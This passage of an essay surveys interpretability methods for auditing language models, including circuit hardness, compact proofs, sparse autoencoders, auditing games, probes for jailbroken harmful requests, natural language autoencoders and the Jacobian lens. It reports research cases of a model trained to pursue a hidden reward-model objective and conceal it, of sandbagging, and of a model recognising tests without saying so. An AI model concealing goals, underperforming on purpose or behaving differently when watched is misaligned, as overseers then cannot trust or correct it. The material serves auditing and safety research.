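Adolfi and colleagues proved that many such problems are NP-hard, so no known fast method solves every case. Making the network shallower doesn't generally help, and several kinds of approximation are also intractable. Some problems are harder still. To find a global circuit, for example, someone has to find a group of neurons that works and also show that no input makes it fail.

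They also found easier problems that are still useful. One is to find a circuit that may contain unnecessary neurons but has at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes it fail. If a network's neurons are removed one at a time in a fixed order, for a single input, the full network gives the right output and the empty one does not (ignoring trivial cases), so removing some neuron must turn success into failure. With 1,000 neurons, a researcher can find such a point in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. The circuit may be much larger than necessary, but the researcher knows where an intervention will have an effect.

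These hardness results concern the worst case. Computers regularly solve large practical examples of NP-hard problems, training may produce networks that are easier to analyse than the worst possible ones, and an auditor doesn't always need the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues give a good reason not to expect one fast method that works on every network, but they don't prove that nobody can understand a particular language model. They also show that a circuit that matches the model on tested inputs may be much easier to find than one that matches it everywhere.

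### Proofs about a very small model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) came closer to what the fourth premise requires. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they derived a guarantee about a whole model from an understanding of its parts.

Their models read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head and, calculated from its published dimensions, 8,320 parameters. A language model with 2 billion parameters is about 240,000 times larger. The researchers found that the models compare numbers by directing about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next smaller one, and then copy what they attend to. A number's position in the sequence hardly matters.

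The model has only 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so it's possible to test them all. Gross and colleagues used this brute-force proof as a baseline and looked for shorter ones. One shorter proof reduces the problem to sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). Since order has little effect, assuming the worst order each time weakens the result only slightly. Other proofs use more of what the researchers had learned about the model's weights and leave less to check. The table gives averages over 151 models that differed only in their random seeds.

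| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | at least 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | at least 95.3% |
| Use more of the structure of the weights | 2 million | at least 70.2% |

Understanding the model cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million, while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. This supports the idea that people can use an understanding of the parts to guarantee how the whole behaves. But the shortest proofs lowered the guaranteed accuracy much more, and a few of the 102 strategies guaranteed only about three correct answers in a million.

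The loss comes from the parts that nobody understands. In an experiment, a researcher can replace such a part with its average and measure the effect, but a proof has to assume the worst case. Suppose ten components each contribute an unexplained error of 0.1 in either direction, and the right answer scores 0.7 higher than the next one. If the signs were random and independent, the errors would change the answer about 1 per cent of the time. But a researcher who knows nothing about how the errors combine has to allow for a total of 1.0, and so can't prove that the model ever answers correctly. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors as a key obstacle. The best dictionaries for large models leave much more unexplained, and in many more layers.

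The guarantee is also about average accuracy. A model proved right on at least 95.3 per cent of the 16.8 million inputs could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of them, and the proof doesn't identify which. The same approach works for any measure that someone can specify formally, so in principle it could cover rare harmful outputs. But nobody has a definition of deceit comparable to the one-line specification for finding the largest of four numbers.

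Work on formal guarantees has continued. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns ways to discover circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

### Behaviour that no part represents

So far, the difficulty has been the amount of work involved. But reading even a short list of parts may not reveal a behaviour, because the behaviour can follow from the parts without being listed among them. Euclid's axioms, for example, imply that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but none of them states it. Someone who only searched the axioms for that statement would wrongly conclude that they don't settle the question. The same is true of the three harmless office rules, none of which was about leaking secrets.

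In *Styles of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related argument about minds. He argued that a system can compute with something that no part of it represents explicitly. A chess player might look up the rule for moving a knight in an internal rulebook, but something must then read and apply that rule. If this always required another rulebook, the process would never end, so at some point the player must simply be disposed to act in a certain way. Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit.

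A chess program like AlphaZero may choose one move over another after searching through many continuations. A value in its memory records the decision, but there may be no part that represents the reason for it, which is spread over the whole search. Similarly, a bacterium acts in ways that tend to help it reproduce, although presumably nothing in it represents reproduction as a goal. If a language model pursued a harmful goal without representing it, an auditor who looked for a feature representing that goal would find nothing, even if every feature were labelled correctly.

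The addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a modest example from a real language model. The model adds two-digit numbers through many small rules of thumb, and almost none of its features represents the full answer until the last layers. Ameisen and colleagues also explain why even a simple sum needs several features. A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Let p(1) be the contribution of a 1 as the first number, q(4) the contribution of a 4 as the second, and so on. A feature that detects sums of 5 has to fire on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, so p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) must both exceed the threshold. The four contributions together then exceed twice the threshold, so at least one of p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4) must exceed it too, and the feature will also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single feature can therefore detect the sum directly from the two numbers, and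 the model has to combine intermediate features.

A defender of enumeration can accept the argument from tacit knowledge and still keep the fourth premise, which requires only that someone can derive each behaviour from the parts and their connections, as mathematicians derive theorems from axioms. A behaviour doesn't need a part of its own. The argument does rule out auditing a model by searching the labels for "deception" or "bioweapons" and approving it if nothing turns up. The auditor has to do the derivation, which brings back the work that the label search would have avoided.

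Nobody knows how much of what matters for safety is tacit. Researchers have found explicit features for many worrying concepts, and those findings hold however much else is tacit. But it would be surprising if models represented everything we want to know about them in a form we could look up.

### Cyc's derivations and a model's inputs

Cyc and language models both become hard to predict as a whole, but the work that causes this happens at different stages.

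In Cyc, answering a single query can take a lot of computation because the engine has to search for a derivation, and some queries ran out of time even with special-purpose reasoners. A language model has no such search to complete and always produces a next token. For a prompt of a given length, this takes essentially the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard. A model that writes out its reasoning repeats this arithmetic for each token and may write more for a hard question, but the computation per token is still predictable.

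Guaranteeing something about a model is a different problem, because the guarantee has to hold for every input. Running the model is quick, but a computer that tested a trillion inputs per second would need about 3 × 10^27 years to test every ten-token input. Avoiding this requires reasoning about many inputs at once, as Gross and colleagues did, and nobody yet understands the parts of a large model well enough to do that.

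A guarantee about Cyc would also have to cover inputs, since users can describe new situations and ask about them. Even for a fixed set of assertions and a single query, it can be impossible to show that an answer will never follow. If no proof exists, even a complete prover may run forever, and no general method can always tell in advance whether it will. A language model with a limit on input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. Cyc is therefore the harder case in theory, although in practice no one could finish checking either system.

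A guarantee is much easier to disprove than to prove. A single counterexample is enough, whether it is a derivation in Cyc or a prompt to a language model, though the prompt may need a handful of runs if the model chooses its words partly at random. The counterexample may be hard to find, but anyone can check it afterwards.

It's also easier to explain an answer after the system has given it. By then Cyc has finished its search, and its justification lists the assertions the engine used. For a language model, the input is fixed, so researchers can trace the few hundred features per token that fired and ignore the rest. Cyc has a clear advantage here, because its justification is the actual argument behind the answer and requires no extra work to produce. An attribution graph takes hours to understand, includes error terms that nobody can interpret, and gives a satisfying account only about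 a quarter of the time.

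## What audits with incomplete dictionaries have found

Showing that something exists in a model requires much less than the four premises. An auditor who sees one strange answer can check which features fired while the model produced it, and a dictionary with large gaps may still contain the feature that explains the answer. Some of Cyc's most useful medical work similarly explained links that statistical methods had already found.

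### From a strange answer to a tested explanation

An audit by search has four steps:

1. Find a transcript in which the model does something worrying.
2. Record which features fired, and rank them.
3. Read the labels and example passages of the highest-ranked features, and form a hypothesis about what caused the behaviour.
4. Test the hypothesis by changing the strength of those features, or by writing new prompts on which it predicts a different answer.

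Auditors spend much of their effort ranking features. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or the choice of a particular word. Ranking features by their estimated effect, as in the search for circuits, usually works better than ranking them by strength, because a strong feature may have little to do with the behaviour. For example, a feature of strength 10 that raises the score of the worrying word by 0.01 per unit contributes 0.1, while one of strength 2 that raises it by 0.5 per unit contributes 1. Auditors can also compare the transcript with a similar one in which the model behaves normally, and keep only the features that differ.

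Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme tried to shorten the list of features by averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. They tested this on a small open model that was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the SAE trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

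A language model compared features from both kinds of SAE and rated the averaged ones the better description of the turn 77 per cent of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74 per cent of the time with the averaged features, compared with 95 per cent with ordinary ones. Averaging also hides brief events, because a feature that fires on one token in a 500-token turn adds only a five-hundredth of its strength to the average. An auditor could therefore miss a model's single decision to deceive.

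*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an investigation from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Testers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. It might have been deliberately misreporting what the tool returned or relying on its own calculation. An attribution graph supported the second explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 had fired while the model was still reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the features for the 92 in the tool's result.

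### A model with a hidden objective

In most real audits, nobody knows the right explanation, so it's hard to tell how well an auditing method works. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025).

The researchers gave their model the objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Then they trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was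 doing so, keeping the other five as a test. The model acted on biases it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than the 47 it was trained to act on.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

The successful teams used SAEs among other tools, but the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. A team could notice a feature that fired on a suspicious answer, look up the training documents where it also fired, and find the fictional study there. Ordinary software that searches documents by meaning could do much the same without looking inside the model, and it was a strong competitor when the researchers tried it.

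Later experiments replaced the human teams with a language-model agent, so researchers could repeat the game with different tools. One Anthropic team found that its agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

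They ran their own version with a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the target and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. This time the SAE's training text contained nothing specific to the target. The auditor won if it established that the target knew its habits were documented biases of reward models. Giving the auditor the SAE didn't reliably raise its win rate, whether or not it could also search the training data. The coverage problem had recurred. The SAE had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but it lacked the one the auditor needed, for the general idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

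Access to more training data didn't always help either. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents did better than agents that could search everything. With the full set, agents mostly searched data from the later stages, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to originate there. An agent can therefore lose an auditing game because it searches poorly, even when its tools are good enough to win, and results from one agent may not carry over to another. For a similar reason, *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, has its agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools.

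In another game, the planted flaw was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that the auditors didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. When the researchers later tried publicly available SAEs on two of the models, they could not agree on how much the SAEs would have helped.

All these flaws were artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the target model, and that tools which help find a planted behaviour may help less with one that arose naturally. A narrow round of extra training might leave unusually obvious traces, making a flaw easier to find, but the objective might also be unusually hard for an SAE because only a small set of documents describes it.

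### Detecting harmful requests

Auditors often know what they are looking for. For example, a company might want to detect every request for help with a crime, including requests disguised by a jailbreak. It could use an SAE feature as the detector, or a linear probe, which needs no dictionary. To make a probe, researchers collect activations from prompts with and without a certain property, then fit weights w and an offset b so that w · x + b tends to be positive for activations x from prompts with the property and negative for the others.

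In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with SAE-based detectors for identifying harmful prompts on a Gemma model. They expected the SAE to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a probe can use anything in the activation, including accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, while a detector built from a few readable features might capture only the relevant differences. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and tested on 3,850 others with different jailbreaks. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters without answering it.

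The measure is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fully separate the two groups even on the training data. A detector with about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

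Part of the problem was reconstruction error. The SAE lost information that mattered mainly when the jailbreaks changed. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues could not tell what caused the rest. The model may not represent harmful intent through a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no short list of features for it. Or the concepts may exist and the SAE may have missed or distorted them. Either way, a much simpler method that took little compute worked better on an important task. The researchers decided to give SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They did not call SAEs useless or rule out returning to them, and Google's Gemma 3 dictionaries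 came out later that year.

### A hundred and thirteen tests

Any one task might suit SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 tasks, including recognising basketball players' names, front-page headlines and happy tweets. For each task, they trained detectors in five ordinary ways, such as logistic regression, and chose whichever did best on validation examples. Then they added detectors built from SAE features to the choices and checked whether the result on new test examples improved.

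The practitioner chose an SAE detector for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers also tried very few training examples, very unequal groups and many wrong labels, conditions in which readable features might have been more useful. The SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of them.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues could partly explain why. Anthropic's SAE detector used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. In a further comparison on a random selection of their tasks, its success depended on how good its competitors were:

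| SAE detector reads | Ordinary detectors read | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| whole prompt | last token | 19.6% |
| last token or whole prompt | last token or whole prompt | 8.7% |

Most of the advantage in the second row came from reading more of the prompt. An SAE that beats a weak baseline can easily look more useful than it is, and this had happened in the researchers' own earlier work. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes their results as substantially more negative than the ones they had posted a few months earlier.

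A label can score well on one test and still mislead. One feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at finding the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

These comparisons show that current SAE features are poor detectors of most known concepts, but they are weaker evidence about whether the features are real. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might improve detectors only slightly.

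Linear probes need labelled examples, so a probe for harmful requests won't reveal that a model is tailoring its answers to score well with its reward model. Probes also produce many false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. In a million requests, it will flag 99 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. A company can still use the probe to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

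### Concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), three of whom also developed the theory of atomic features, argue in *Position* that researchers had been testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, someone names a concept and the method acts on it. Probes, prompts and ordinary training all do this well. In discovery, the concept is what researchers are trying to find, so they can't collect labelled examples of it for a probe.

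Their main example is a study of which news headlines attract the most readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, including asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful.

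The same method can find problems with how developers train language models. In one study, it showed that people comparing pairs of answers often preferred toxic ones and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A company that trains a model on such judgements would want to know about these preferences but might not think to look for them.

Discovery also seems able to tolerate an unreliable feature. If a feature's label leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can have every headline checked for protests directly, without the feature. If the suspicion was wrong, the check will show it. A detector has no such check, so every failure of the feature becomes a failure of the detector. But checking protects only against false hypotheses. If the dictionary has no feature for the concept that matters, it gives the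 researcher no hypothesis to check.

The distinction explains most of the negative results well. Smith and colleagues also found SAEs useful for discovery during their own negative study. One of the features that best separated harmful examples from harmless ones fired on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

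It is less clear that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used a feature to find an accidental clue in one of their datasets. Text by a language model usually ended with a full stop, while text by people more often ended with a space. But when they ran an ordinary detector over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same conclusion. The hidden-objective game is also a discovery task, and the SAE trained on general text didn't help there. Peng and colleagues have good evidence that SAEs can find things nobody specified, but an auditor still has to compare SAEs with simpler methods on each problem.

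### Features in system cards

Developers now use SAEs in real audits, though mostly as one tool among several. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* (2025), a research digest, credits Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with introducing audits of a model's internals. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tried using SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations) to investigate the model's behaviour. It used them alongside many behavioural tests, including tests for sabotage and for exploiting flaws in task scoring.

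The card for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. Its SAE came from about two thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card. The auditors used gradients to estimate which features influenced a worrying output, as in the ranking example above. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels are best treated as hypotheses rather than diagnoses, given the experiment in which suppressing security-risk features made the model less safe.

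The auditors used a dictionary for one layer to investigate behaviour they had noticed or concerns they already had. This can strengthen or weaken a particular suspicion, but it is far from enumeration, so it can't guarantee that there are no other problems.

### Descriptions in words

An SAE can describe an activation only with entries from its dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this limit with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. It has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. One receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first part for descriptions from which the second can reconstruct the original accurately:

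activation x → description z → rebuilt activation x̂, with reward −‖x − x̂‖²

The reward does not require the description, z, to be readable, and in early experiments some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries of passages, and penalised straying too far from normal writing. The finished versions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. Translating the descriptions into French or shuffling their points hardly affected the reconstructions, so the two parts were probably not relying on a hidden code.

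Agents could win the hidden-objective game with these descriptions but not with the SAE, and they didn't need access to the training data. An agent would get the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and find phrases such as "known reward model biases". Agents with the descriptions did not find significantly more of the individual biases, but they were better at working out what connected them. The researchers found that the earlier scoring rules undervalued evidence from inside the model, so they changed the rules to give credit for it. That is reasonable, but it makes the win rates hard to compare with those of earlier games.

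The method has also helped explain natural behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt justified it, as though the user were a Russian speaker. This led the auditors to look for faulty training examples, and they found English translations of prompts paired with answers still in the original language.

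But the descriptions contain many false statements. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The researchers could catch that error by reading the passage, but they can't check claims about the model's plans that way. General themes are more often correct than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues established both patterns only for claims about the text, so an auditor has to assume that they also hold for claims about the model.

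The descriptions can also miss things that are certainly there. The researchers used them to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it in its answer, checking 50 random tokens per transcript. They found such signs in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. But in a blackmail scenario, the model's open statements that it might be in a test were more common than signs of this in the descriptions. The sample often missed the relevant part of a long answer. If 1 per cent of tokens carry a sign, 50 random tokens have a 61 per cent chance of containing none. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the open statement didn't mention a test, so a larger sample would not have solved the whole problem.

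What an audit finds also depends on the layer. In the hidden-objective model, descriptions from a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, while those from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An auditor who had chosen the later layer would have seen the biases but not what explained them.

Activation oracles let an auditor ask a specific question, such as whether the model recognises that it is being tested. This saves reading, but the question suggests an answer. The oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained gave confident false answers, and simple rewording could move their scores by 10 per cent in either direction. Activation oracles are also less suited to finding something nobody has thought to ask about.

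### Words the model is disposed to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that replaces the learned dictionary with the model's own vocabulary. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose that moving an activation by 0.1 in some direction raises the later score of "fake" by 0.2 in one context, 0.3 in a second and 0.1 in a third. The average effect is 2 per unit of movement. The lens computes such averages for every direction at once, over a thousand prompts. If h is an activation at some layer and h_final is an activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one, it uses the matrix

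J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying an activation by J, then applying the model's usual step for turning a final activation into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to mention something from the role it plays in one prompt.

The words at the top of the list are often neither in the prompt nor in the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens returned "halfway" and "done" along the way. In safety tests, it returned words such as "leverage", "panic" and "fictional". When the researchers removed directions linked to recognising a test, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. For two models trained to misbehave, the lens returned "reward" and "bias" for the one that exploited the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for the one disposed to write malicious code.

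The lens avoids some of the trouble with feature dictionaries because its words come from the model's tokenizer, so two teams will start from the same list and nobody has to write labels. But each entry is a single token, and many important concepts need more than one. A reader who already suspects reward-model bias would recognize it from "bias" and "reward", but other readers might not. The researchers have extensions for some longer phrases. The lens also relies on the average effects of small changes, so it can miss a concept that affects the output only in unusual contexts or above a threshold. Its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model.

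A more basic limit is that the lens can detect only what the model could put into words. The researchers estimate that most of the model's features lie outside this part of its activity. When they suppressed that part, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens may therefore be good at revealing a plan that the model has to work out step by step, but it might never reveal a harmful habit that runs automatically, as the rules of thumb for addition do.
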